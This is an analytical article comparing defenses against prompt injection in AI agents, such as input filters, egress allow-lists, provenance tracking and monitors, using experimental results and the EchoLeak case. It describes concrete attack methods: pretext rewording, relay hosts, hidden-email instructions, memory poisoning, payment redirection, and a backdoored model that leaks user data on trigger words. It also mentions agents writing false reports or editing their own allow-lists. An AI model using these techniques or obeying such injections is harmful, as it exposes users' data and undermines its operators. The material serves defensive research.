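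CaMeL also retries failed programs, using software that does not track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Garby and colleagues wrote Randori in a language whose label tracking they had already shown to be sound with a computer-checked proof. The proof does not rule out leaks through whether a program finishes, and it holds only if the developer has labelled the sources correctly.

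### Who writes the policies

AgentDojo simulates just four settings, yet CaMeL needed 28 policies for the tools that take actions and labelling rules for 46 others. A company with hundreds of tools would have to write and maintain far more. Developers must also document the format of every tool's output, because CaMeL's planner writes code to process results it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools.

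Some labels already exist. Software can use an email's recipient list or a document's sharing settings to determine who may read it. These labels are only as accurate as the permissions behind them, which can be years out of date, as in Bertram's example of the board papers.

Deciding what to allow is harder to automate. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defense that didn't just add more AI. But he is nervous about any system that asks users to think about security policies. If the policies are too strict, users face constant requests for approval.

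Microsoft researchers have tried to reduce those requests by giving the planner the policies, so that it can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), their planner, Prudentia, completed more tasks with less human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without giving them to the planner.

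## The two defenses measured side by side

Most experiments test either a filter or an egress control, each against its own attacks, so their results are hard to compare. Lan and colleagues (2026) and Rahman and Kim (2026) each attacked one kind of agent and tested both types of defense. Egress controls did best in both studies, but partly because of how the researchers set up the tests.

### Eight conditions on a small model

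Besides splitting the secret, Lan and colleagues varied whether the hidden instructions were in a page's title, description, body or link text, and whether the page arrived directly or through redirects. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times on qwen2.5:7b. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless. In 120 further runs with clean pages, the agent never contacted that server, so the injections must have caused the leaks.

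To compare defenses, the researchers kept the simplest combination, a request placed in the page body for the whole secret, and ran it 30 times under each condition.

| Defense | Agent tried to leak | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt that forbids obeying web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
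| System prompt and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Destination allow-list | 100% | 0% |
| Rule against suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Keyword filter on outgoing addresses | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter on outgoing addresses | 0% | 0% |

The experiment compares egress control with model hardening, in the form of the system prompt and the delimiters. It doesn't test an input filter. The results show that a small model often ignores a warning, but not that adding delimiters to the prompt helped, because the difference between 20 leaks in 30 runs and 17 is well within chance.

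The allow-list blocked all 30 attempts, as it would block requests to any host not on the list. It contained three of an imaginary company's own hosts and example.com, while the attacker used evil-collector.net, a name the researchers chose because no reasonable list would include it. The result confirms that the software worked, but it can't show how often a real list would contain a host that outsiders can use, as Superhuman's did. The test also couldn't show whether the list would interfere with the user's work, because the software had already fetched the page and the agent had no legitimate reason to send anything.

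The rule against suspicious addresses is less convincing. It blocked numerical addresses, some unusual domain endings, and paths containing words such as "steal" or "collect". The attack sent its data to the path "/collect", so an attacker could have avoided that part of the rule by renaming the path. The researchers call this defense redirect detection, but these runs involved no redirects.

The attempt rates are harder to explain. The keyword filter, like the entropy filter, acts only after the model has written its call, yet attempts fell to seven in 30 runs, a drop far too large to be chance. The filter would have let an encoded key through to the attacker's server, but nothing arrived there, which counts against Lan and colleagues' suggestion that the model sometimes encoded the key when the filter was on. Some other difference between the conditions probably changed the model's behaviour.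 If so, it may also have contributed to the apparent benefit of the system prompt. The allow-list condition is the only one in which the defense itself clearly stopped the leaks.

### The same theft in different words

Rahman and Kim tried ten kinds of openly worded attack on gpt-4o, 20 times each, using the same made-up token as in their encoding tests. None of the 200 attempts succeeded. They then reworded the attacks so that the leak looked like part of the task. Some pages presented the token as a checksum or a configuration value that the request required, and others gave the attacker's server a name similar to that of the one trusted host. Two of the seven reworded pages succeeded every time. Rewording also greatly increased leaks on four of the other five models. On mistral:7b, leaks rose only from 26.0% to 27.5%.

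Instructing gpt-4o to keep the token confidential made little difference. Reworded attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time with the instruction and 38.1% without it, a smaller gap than the researchers saw between two identical runs. The injected text seemed to work by passing as a description of the task, rather than by overcoming any resistance to leaking.

An attacker can try several wordings. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of the checksum page, and these succeeded 52% of the time on average. They calculated a 96% chance that at least one of three paraphrases chosen at random would work. The 96% figure applies only to one model and one trick already known to work. When the researchers wrote 13 new pages around other pretexts, all 130 attempts failed. So an attacker may struggle to find a first page that works, but can then easily reword it.

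The defenses differed more in what their results mean than in the results themselves.

| Defense | Model | Result on reworded attacks | Basis of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model that reads the page | gpt-4o-mini as judge | Missed 0 of 80 | Measured, with a prompt tailored to these attacks |
| Rule against sending the token "in any form" | gpt-4o | 0 of 120 leaked | Measured, and sensitive to wording |
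| SecAlign | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.5% leaked | Measured |
| Destination allow-list | Llama 3.1 8B | 0% leaked | By construction |
| Planner and reader split | Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 80 leaked | Mostly by construction |

The allow-list had to score zero by construction, whatever the page contained, because Rahman and Kim counted a leak only if the token reached a host other than the trusted one, and the allow-list refused every request to such a host. In the split design, an injection can't make the reader leak the token, because only the planner holds it. The planner could still leak it by mistake. Rahman and Kim mention one such leak in 100 trials but don't reconcile it with the 0 in 100 they report for openly worded attacks.

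These zeros are a strength because they will hold for new wordings and new models. But they depend on the test's assumptions. If the trusted host forwarded data to strangers, the allow-list would still score zero even though the token had leaked.

SecAlign's failure is a measured result. To check that they had installed it correctly, the researchers tried a standard injection telling the model to print a certain phrase. The undefended model obeyed all 20 times, and the model with SecAlign never did. SecAlign's training evidently did not carry over to an agent with tools. Without any defense, the same model leaked 21.2% of the time in this setup, but the results vary too much between runs to show that SecAlign made leaks more frequent.

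The judge model also flagged all 30 pages that asked for unusual encodings, and no clean pages. This is better than any filter did against adaptive attackers, but it is an upper bound, because the judge was prompted to look for instructions to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret, exactly what these attacks contained, and nobody tried to write a page that would deceive it. A harder test of false positives would use programming documentation, which often includes instructions to add a token to a request.

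The rule in the second row shows how much such lists depend on their wording. When the researchers removed the phrase "in any form" but kept the list of specific forbidden behaviours, leaks rose from zero to 48.8%.

Finally, they tried four of their pages on the ChatGPT product, using a made-up secret in their own account. None of the 48 valid trials leaked it. They could not tell whether this was due to a different model, a filter, a stricter system prompt or something else. They also counted a leak only when the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply, whereas gpt-4o's leaks had mostly been in outgoing requests, so the result provides little evidence about ChatGPT's egress controls. With so few trials, the true leak rate could be as high as 7.4%.

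### Longer tasks, with the cost counted

In both studies, an agent could do its job without sending anything, which hides the main drawback of an egress control. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured how many of AgentDojo's multi-step tasks the agent finished. They placed two language-model checks around GPT-4o. The "sanitizer" is an input filter that rewrites each tool result to remove suspected instructions. The "minimizer" is an egress control that strips each outgoing call of data the user's task doesn't require.

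| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0% |

Here the input filter did better on every measure. The minimizer helped mainly when the attacker wanted private data, and many AgentDojo attacks have other goals. It also left the injection in the agent's context, and the agent finished no more tasks under attack than an undefended one. The sanitizer removed most of the hostile text before the agent read it, and the agent continued its task. The minimizer is a weak example of an egress control, because it checks whether data is necessary instead of limiting where it goes.

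The sanitizer's perfect score did not hold when Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked it on the Slack tasks with disguised injections and an automated attacker that knew about the defense. These attacks succeeded in 30% of cases against the sanitizer and 75.5% against PromptArmor, another filter that uses a language model (and shares its name with the security firm). The researchers did not report the same test for the minimizer.

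In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) compared prompts, a detector and several monitors as defenses on 13 tasks. They tested each defense against 156 attacks on each of two small open models. A monitor is ordinary software that checks each tool call before it runs. It covers more than an egress control because it can also refuse to delete a file or change a machine's settings. The strictest monitor allowed only the actions that the user's request called for and limited where confidential data could go.

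| Defense | Attack succeeds, Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks completed, Qwen2.5-7B | Attack succeeds, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Tasks completed, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 99% | 66% | 50% |
| Warning in the prompt | 55% | 100% | 65% | 59% |
| Warning and Spotlighting | 40% | 100% | 42% | 54% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 0% | 100% | 10% | 37% |
| List of permitted tools | 67% | 99% | 42% | 78% |
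| Hardened checks on arguments | 22% | 95% | 9% | 68% |
| Strictest monitor | 8% | 99% | 1% | 71% |

On the larger model, the detector did better than the strictest monitor and did not reduce the number of completed tasks. In each case the detector was the agent's own model with a different prompt, which may explain why it did worse on the smaller one. The attacks did not adapt, so these figures provide little evidence about a persistent attacker. The researchers' simulation had assumed that repeated attempts would eventually get past any filter, but they acknowledge that the detector's results on real models did not support this assumption.

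Every attack that the strictest monitor let through belonged to one task, in which the agent wrote a false statement into a report it was allowed to write. This was true for both models, though their success rates differed. An operator can therefore list what such a monitor will fail to stop before choosing a model. But part of the monitor's success comes from the experiment's design, because the researchers used the same list of authorised actions to run the monitor and to judge whether an attack had succeeded. A real developer has to work out that list from a user's request, and may get it wrong.

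A simple list of permitted tools did poorly because most attacks used a tool that the task needed. The checks on arguments depend on careful programming. Of 33 ways to disguise a harmful call, a simple version of the checks would have admitted 18 and the hardened version 6. The two versions scored about the same in the table's experiment only because the models did not disguise their calls.

Almost every defense performs worse on more realistic tasks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that average seven steps and that the agent can't fully plan in advance. Each task includes a useful instruction from a third party, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. With GPT-4o and no defense, the agent completed 53% of tasks and attacks succeeded 38% of the time. Protect AI's classifier cut the attack success rate to 0.9%, but the agent completed no tasks because the classifier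 couldn't tell helpful instructions from hostile ones. With PIGuard, the agent completed 10% of tasks.

CaMeL also stopped every attack but completed no tasks, since it has to write its plan before reading anything. An agent that does no work can't be hijacked, so its 0% attack success rate is not evidence of useful security. MetaSecAlign, a hardened model, had the best balance, with 55% of tasks completed and 9% of attacks successful. None of the ten defenses was a plain destination allow-list, and all the attacks used one fixed template.

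Attacks that unfold over many steps are hard for both families. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, tested 11 existing defenses alongside their own, which derives permissions from the user's request and checks every call against them. On Qwen3-max with the PromptArmor filter, 0.8% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but 60.3% succeeded on AgentLAB, where the attacker spreads the injection across several records. The success rate rose from 0% to 35.2% with CaMeL and from 0% to 29.4% with ToolFence. ToolFence had little effect on ordinary AgentLAB tasks, of which the agent completed 61.1% with it and 62.4% with no defense. ToolFence's inventors ran these tests themselves, using attacks that nobody had adapted to it.

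### Harms that a leak score misses

Lan and colleagues, like Rahman and Kim, scored only leaks, so a defense that prevented leaks and nothing else could get a perfect score. The benchmark in *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a command line and 40 long tasks, and only 11 of its 56 attack scenarios involve stealing data. The other 45 involve tampering with data, gaining extra privileges, disabling safeguards or bringing in untrustworthy software. An allow-list might stop some of these, for example by blocking a download from an unknown host, but most don't involve a forbidden destination.

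Across 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. On a harder subset, filters built to screen chat messages cut the rate from 58.2% to about 44%, while hardened prompts cut it to 14.3%, with uneven losses in completed work. Hardened prompts helped much more here than in Lan and colleagues' test, so their value evidently depends on the model and the task. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the most recent models in any of the comparisons, and both predate the models companies now sell.

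When a coding agent follows an injected instruction to erase a directory, the command runs on the user's machine and sends no data out, so an egress control has nothing to check.

The false report in Aljumaily and colleagues' study sent nothing to an outsider. They rated its severity 3 out of 10 because they scored each tool instead of each message, even though the report falsely described a pressure reading as normal. They suggest that operators who consider such reports more serious should have a person review them at a lower threshold.

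Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and an attacker's message supplies a different account number. The bank, tool and amount are all correct, and an allow-list would let the payment through because the bank is a permitted destination. To stop this, a defense has to check whether the account number came from the bill. When Li, Cao and Xiao removed ToolFence's checks on such values in tests with Llama 3.3 70B, successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Checking the source isn't always enough. In a separate test, ToolFence still allowed five unauthorised calls, all from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as that of a new landlord.

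An injection can poison an agent's memory by having it save a false fact or a standing instruction for later sessions. Egress controls don't stop this because saving a memory sends nothing to an outsider. They may block a leak that the memory causes weeks later, but the agent will keep acting on the memory in other ways. ToolFence handles one version of this problem by treating a remembered approval as ordinary data, so permission given for one task doesn't carry over to the next.

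**Leaks to an insider.** An allow-list that permits all email to a company's own domain won't stop an injection from making the agent send confidential board papers to an employee who isn't entitled to see them. Provenance labels that name the permitted readers would stop the message.

An input filter would prevent all five of these harms whenever it recognised the injection.

### Leaks with no injection to find

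Some leaks begin inside the model, which an input filter does not inspect. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built an attack called Back-Reveal, in which the attacker publishes a fine-tuned open model as a helpful specialist assistant. The model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that training has tied to a trigger. The triggers are combinations of ordinary words from the specialist subject, so a user sets one off by asking a normal question. The model then looks up what the agent has stored about the user, encodes it, and sends it to the attacker in what looks like a search request.

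The researchers tested the backdoor on three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using invented user data. It activated in more than 94% of triggered queries on every model. With triggers of two or more words, it activated in at most 0.3% of unrelated queries. Scores on a general test of conversation fell by less than 1%, so a buyer who ran that test would probably not notice the backdoor.

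The first theft requires no hostile text from outside, because the user's question is harmless and the instruction to steal is in the model's weights. Model hardening doesn't help either, since the attacker made the model.

The filters act only after the attacker's server has the user's data, when it replies with text meant to draw more information out of the user. Zhang and Pei ran these replies through a search-result ranker and then through one of two filters, NeMo Guardrails or LLM Guard. Replies that explicitly requested personal details got through 40.3% of the time with NeMo Guardrails and 27.1% with LLM Guard. When a second model rewrote the requests as hints in factual prose, the rates rose to 86.7% and 81.2%. Replies with no such request nearly always passed, as they should, since they contained only relevant information.

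The researchers estimate that five turns of conversation would expose about eight of ten personal details, assuming users keep answering. They calculated this from the separate success rates. If the attack had only a 50% chance of continuing at each turn, the estimate would fall to 2.6 details.

Zhang and Pei recommend egress controls but did not test any. An allow-list should block the request if the attacker's server isn't on it. But the server poses as a useful source of documentation, and someone who trusts the model enough to install it might also approve the search service that comes with it. A rule against addresses the model has composed would be safer, as would a label on the user's stored data that restricts where it can go. Software outside the model enforces both, so they don't depend on the model being trustworthy.

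Honest mistakes are a more common reason to check what an agent sends out. In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests without attacks, Qwen2.5-1.5B took an unauthorised action in 40% of runs with no defense. The strictest monitor blocked all such actions, and the share of tasks completed rose from 50% to 71%. The 7B model made no such mistakes, so a capable agent would gain less from monitoring. But even a careful agent can misread which of two customers a file belongs to, and an input filter isn't designed to flag a file that contains no instructions.

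### Which defense covers which harm

The table assumes that each defense works as its designers intended. "Address limits" covers both allow-lists and rules about exact addresses.

| Harm | Input filter | Address limits | Content inspection | Provenance tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection leaks data to an outsider | If it recognises the injection | Yes, unless a permitted host or a choice of address carries the data | If the data is in a recognisable form | Yes, if the labels are right, except for what the agent's choices reveal |
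| Injection leaks data to an insider | If it recognises the injection | No, if the insider is a permitted recipient | Only with a rule for that recipient | Yes, if labels name the permitted readers |
| Backdoored model leaks data | No | Yes, unless the attacker's server is permitted | Rarely, because the model can encode the data | Yes, if stored data carries labels |
| Agent leaks data by honest mistake | No | If the destination is not permitted | Often, because nobody has disguised the data | Yes, if the labels are right |
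| Injection deletes or alters files | If it recognises the injection | No | No | If the policy covers those actions |
| Injection causes a false answer | If it recognises the injection | No | No | No, though a label can warn the user |
| Injection redirects a payment | If it recognises the injection | No, if the payment service is permitted | No | Yes, unless the user told the agent to trust the altered source |
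| Injection poisons memory | If it recognises the injection | No, though it may block a later leak | No, though it may block a later leak | If labels stay with the stored text |

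## Whether two layers fail independently

Input filters and egress controls overlap on one harm, an injection that leaks data to an outsider. A developer who uses both hopes that the egress control will stop most of the attacks the filter misses. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the share of attacks that get past both layers only if the layers fail independently. In that case, if the filter misses one attack in ten and the egress control misses one in twenty, one in 200 will get through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this multiplication and says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". People use the word "independently" in at least three ways.

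### Three meanings of "independent"

Two layers fail independently if the chance that both fail equals the product of their separate failure rates. In that case, learning that the filter missed an attack doesn't change the odds that the egress control will miss it too.

Layers are functionally independent if they base their decisions on different information. For example, a filter might check the wording of an email while a firewall checks only the host name in a request.

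They are adversarially independent if the work an attacker puts into beating one does not help with the other.

Two layers can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a filter and a firewall use different information, but their failures will still be correlated if the same skilled attackers tend to get past both.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, trace the confusion over the word "independent" to early work on reliable software. Researchers had "independent" teams write "independent" versions of a program, hoping the versions would fail "independently". Only the last use has a formal definition, and independence in that sense doesn't follow from the other two.

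### From miss rates to leaks

For attacks that the acting model would obey,

P(leak) = P(filter misses) × P(egress control fails, given that the filter missed).

This formula holds whether or not the layers are independent. Few people measure its second factor, and replacing it with the egress control's ordinary failure rate is a mistake.

Counting only the attacks the model would obey also matters, because a filter can stop a different share of them for each model. Anthropic's probes, for example, stopped a much larger share of the attempts that would have worked on Opus 5 than of those that would have worked on Sonnet 5. A model can also be less likely to obey the attacks that get past a filter, which helps the defender. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) reports that, for four types of attack, GLM-5 obeyed 3.8% of the injections that got past a filter (3 of 79), compared with 14.1% when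 there was no filter. Perhaps wording bland enough to pass the filter was also less persuasive.

If two layers have miss rates *p* and *q*, and the correlation between their failures is *φ*, then

P(both miss) = *pq* + *φ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

The table applies this to a filter that misses 10% of attacks and an egress control that misses 5%.

| Relation between the failures | Egress control fails after a filter miss | Attacks that leak data |
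|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 0.5% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 25% | 2.5% |
| Complete overlap | 50% | 5% |

With complete overlap, every attack that gets past the egress control also gets past the filter, so the filter prevents no additional leaks. The correlation is then 0.69, the highest possible with these miss rates.

The difference between the first two rows matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly. Over 100 independent attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once 39% of the time at a leak rate of 0.5%, and 92% of the time at 2.5%. A weak layer can be nearly worthless against a persistent attacker. Aljumaily and colleagues calculated that a warning in the prompt of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, reduced an attacker's chance of succeeding within ten attempts only from 99.8% to 99.5%.

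Failures can be correlated even if neither layer affects the other. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and 10% are skilled, and the layers fail independently within each group.

| Attacks | Filter misses | Egress control misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude (90%) | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Skilled (10%) | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| All | 9.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The averages are almost the same as in the previous example, and their product is 0.49%. But the true leak rate is 3.6%, more than seven times as high. An attack that passes the filter has a 91% chance of being skilled, so the egress control fails on 36% of these attacks instead of its average of 4.9%.

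Attackers also control the mix. If half of the attacks were skilled, 18% would leak data, although neither layer had changed.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to improve reliability by having several people write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers accepted it.

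The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed less than 1% of the time. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

The students made similar mistakes without communicating. For example, a program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. More than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

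Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of the voting method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Extra versions still helped. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that in the same data, voting groups of three programs were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs.

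Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already published a model that explains such results. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on input *x*. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability *θ*(*x*)², so for any one input they are independent. But an operator doesn't know which input will come next. Averaged over all inputs,

P(both fail) = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*.

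The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. One program's failure suggests that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with five inputs, where a single program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs both fail 0.37% of the time, while multiplying their individual failure rates predicts 0.0034%.

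*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven defenses against language model jailbreaks and found that their failures were correlated. Much of the correlation arose because some harmful requests get past the undefended model more easily than others. Accounting for that difference removed 71% of the association among most pairs of defenses.

A filter and an egress control work differently, so an attack that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Strigini give the equation for this case, using two intrusion detectors, A and B:

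P(both miss) = *Q*<sub>A</sub>*Q*<sub>B</sub> + covariance of *θ*<sub>A</sub> and *θ*<sub>B</sub>.

*Q*<sub>A</sub> and *Q*<sub>B</sub> are the detectors' average miss rates, and *θ* is now the chance of missing a particular attack. The covariance is positive when the detectors struggle with the same attacks, as in the example of crude and skilled attackers. It is negative when each is strong where the other is weak, and the pair then misses fewer attacks than it would if the detectors failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini call the deliberate pursuit of this "tailored diversity". A developer choosing an egress control should therefore ask how well it stops the attacks that the filter misses. The control that does this best may not have the best average score.

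### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a well-documented case of one attack bypassing a series of defenses. Aim Labs (now Cato AI Labs) found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. The attacker sent the victim one email, and the theft happened when the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary work question. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how the attack got past each defense.

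| Defense | What it checked | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Incoming email | The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Copilot's answer | The answer used a less common way of writing a link, with the address on a separate line |
| Image removal | Copilot's answer | The image used the same less common format |
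| Content security policy | Host that supplied the image | The image came through a permitted Microsoft Teams address that would fetch any other address |

The attacker also had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. Aim Labs repeated the instructions in one long email under headings such as employee onboarding and leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many different questions. Aim Labs also included an instruction not to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, which kept it out of Copilot's answer.

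Link removal and image removal count as two defenses, but a single gap in how the software recognised links defeated both. Willison (2025) points out that Microsoft had filtered the usual format for each and overlooked the alternative.

The other failures had different causes. The classifier missed the email because it read like a note to a colleague. Ravia says good collections of real injections for training such classifiers are scarce. The content security policy failed because one of its many permitted hosts relayed requests. The attacker had to find that relay and get past the classifier separately, since doing one didn't help with the other. The classifier, the markup filter and the policy were therefore close to adversarially independent, but a single email still got past all three.

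That was possible because the researchers could work on one obstacle at a time. They first produced a link that the victim had to click, then an image that would load automatically. The page's content security policy blocked the image, so they searched the hosts it permitted for a relay. They could read the whole list because the browser receives the policy with the page. They found a SharePoint address that worked only if the victim accepted an invitation, and then the Teams address, which required no action.

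Suppose one wording in 100 gets past a filter and one route in 100 gets past an egress control. An attacker who can see which layer stopped an attempt needs about 200 tries on average, 100 to find the wording and 100 more to find the route using that wording. An attacker who can see only whether the data arrived has to get both right in the same try, which takes about 10,000 tries on average. Independent layers therefore multiply an attacker's work only if the attacker can't test them separately. To test them separately, an attacker can use the method McHugh describes for testers, which divides an injection into components that can be varied one at a time, including concealment from filters and the return channel.

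Once the researchers had a complete chain, they could reuse it. For that email and that relay, each defense's chance of failing was close to 100%, rather than 5% or 10%. Ravia believes no administrator setting or user behavior could have prevented the attack.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the details in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that used it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes later changes to Copilot, including one that strips the overlooked formats from incoming outside content and, reportedly, new options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Those options would make Copilot less useful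 but would keep an attacker's text, however worded, away from internal data.

### What can make both layers fail

Reliability engineers use the term "common cause" for a single fault that disables several protections. The most obvious one here is using the same language model to judge both incoming text and outgoing calls. A model that mistakes an attacker's email for a genuine compliance request may also judge it reasonable to send data to the "compliance" site.

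Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different checks on agents' actions fail together. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in the text of a proposed action, and the others were language-model judges. Yang ran the checks on 560 actions that they should have blocked.

| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
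|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The judges' mistakes overlapped heavily, while the rules and the judge failed almost independently. Yang calculates that two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, depending on the pair, and that the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.8 to 2.1.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other layers. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

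Yang's results are only indirect evidence about filters paired with egress controls, because all the checks examined outgoing actions. The tests also included no attacker who adapted to the checks. On an unfamiliar set of actions, the rules missed 52.9% of those they should have blocked, and the failures of paired rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

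Choosing judges from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and judges from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found higher correlation between models from the same developer. It also found higher correlation between more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as their capabilities improve. None of the three papers measured prompt injection, but they suggest that a stronger judge won't necessarily be more independent.

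Small classifiers can share blind spots too. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested classifiers from two developers, PromptGuard 2 and one from Protect AI, on 19 bundles of text. Both caught all three obvious jailbreaks used as a control, but neither flagged any of the bundles, so running both would have caught none of them either.

The two layers can also fail together if both depend on reading the text. If a developer uses the same decoding software in the input filter and the outgoing content check, an encoding the software doesn't recognise can hide the instructions on the way in and the data on the way out. Encryption, which hid the instructions in Adversa AI's attack on Grok, could hide the stolen data too.

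Exceptions for trusted hosts can also make both layers fail together. A company might exempt github.com pages from input filtering because its programmers use them all day, and allow outgoing requests to github.com for the same reason. A single mistaken belief about who can publish on the site then weakens both layers. In Invariant Labs' attack, the injection arrived in a GitHub issue and the data left in a GitHub pull request.

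trackr.live connects EchoLeak with SearchLeak, disclosed a year later, because both used a trusted Microsoft service as a relay. It recommends refusing any service that will fetch an address on request, even on a permitted host. Listing the path as well as the host in a content security policy isn't enough, because browsers ignore the path after a redirect.

Both layers can fail together if the same administrator controls them. An administrator whose agent keeps failing before a deadline may turn off the filter and open the allow-list, and an intruder who takes over that account can do the same. A company can reduce this risk by having its network team manage the allow-list separately, but people will then wait longer for legitimate changes.

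### Pairing a filter with a destination rule

A filter paired with a destination rule comes closest to functional independence. The rule is applied only to the destination, not to the injection or the stolen data, so it can't share the filter's mistakes about wording. It also uses no language model that a plausible story could deceive.

Littlewood and Strigini's work makes this more precise. They show that the covariance within a category of attacks is zero if one of the layers treats every attack in that category alike. Suppose we sort attacks by destination, and every outgoing channel passes through the rule. The rule then stops every attack that uses an unlisted destination, and none that uses a permitted host where the attacker can retrieve the data. For attacks that the model would obey,

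P(leak) = P(attack uses such a host) × P(filter misses, given that it does).

If 5% of attacks use an allow-listed host that can relay data to the attacker, and the filter misses 10% of those, 0.5% of all attacks will leak data. But an attacker who has searched the allow-list for a relay has probably tested the wording of the injection too. If the filter misses 90% of these attacks, the leak rate is 4.5%. The filter and the egress rule use completely different information, but their failures are correlated because a skilled attacker is more likely to get past both.

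Shared exceptions and shared administrators can also make the two layers fail together. The agent can too, if it has a command line and permission to edit the allow-list. One successful injection could then make it add the attacker's host to the list before sending the data. The operator therefore has to store and enforce the list somewhere the agent can't change it.

The filter matters most when the destination rule has a gap. The attack on Claude Cowork uploaded files to an attacker's account on a permitted host, so the rule was certain to fail, and only the filter or the model itself could have prevented the theft. If no permitted host can relay data to an attacker and no channel bypasses the list of permitted hosts, the filter adds no protection against leaks, though it may still prevent other harms.

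### The dispute over redundancy

In September 2025, The Economist argued that developers should treat language models as Victorian engineers treated iron. Those engineers could not be sure of the iron's quality, so they made their structures stronger than necessary, and many have lasted well over a century. By analogy, AI developers should plan for components to fail by adding redundancy, rather than rely on more training data or better prompts to fix every fault.

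Willison, in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, agrees that building on unpredictable models resembles physical engineering, but rejects the analogy for security because an attacker looks for the one attempt in a hundred that gets through, while a weak beam doesn't move to wherever the load is greatest. Willison therefore sees removing one of the three conditions for theft as the only reliable protection.

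This disagreement long predates language models. *Reliability and Security* (Shostack + Friends, 2004) reports a similar objection from the security researcher Crispin Cowan, who held that redundancy can deal with random faults but flaws induced by attackers need different protection.

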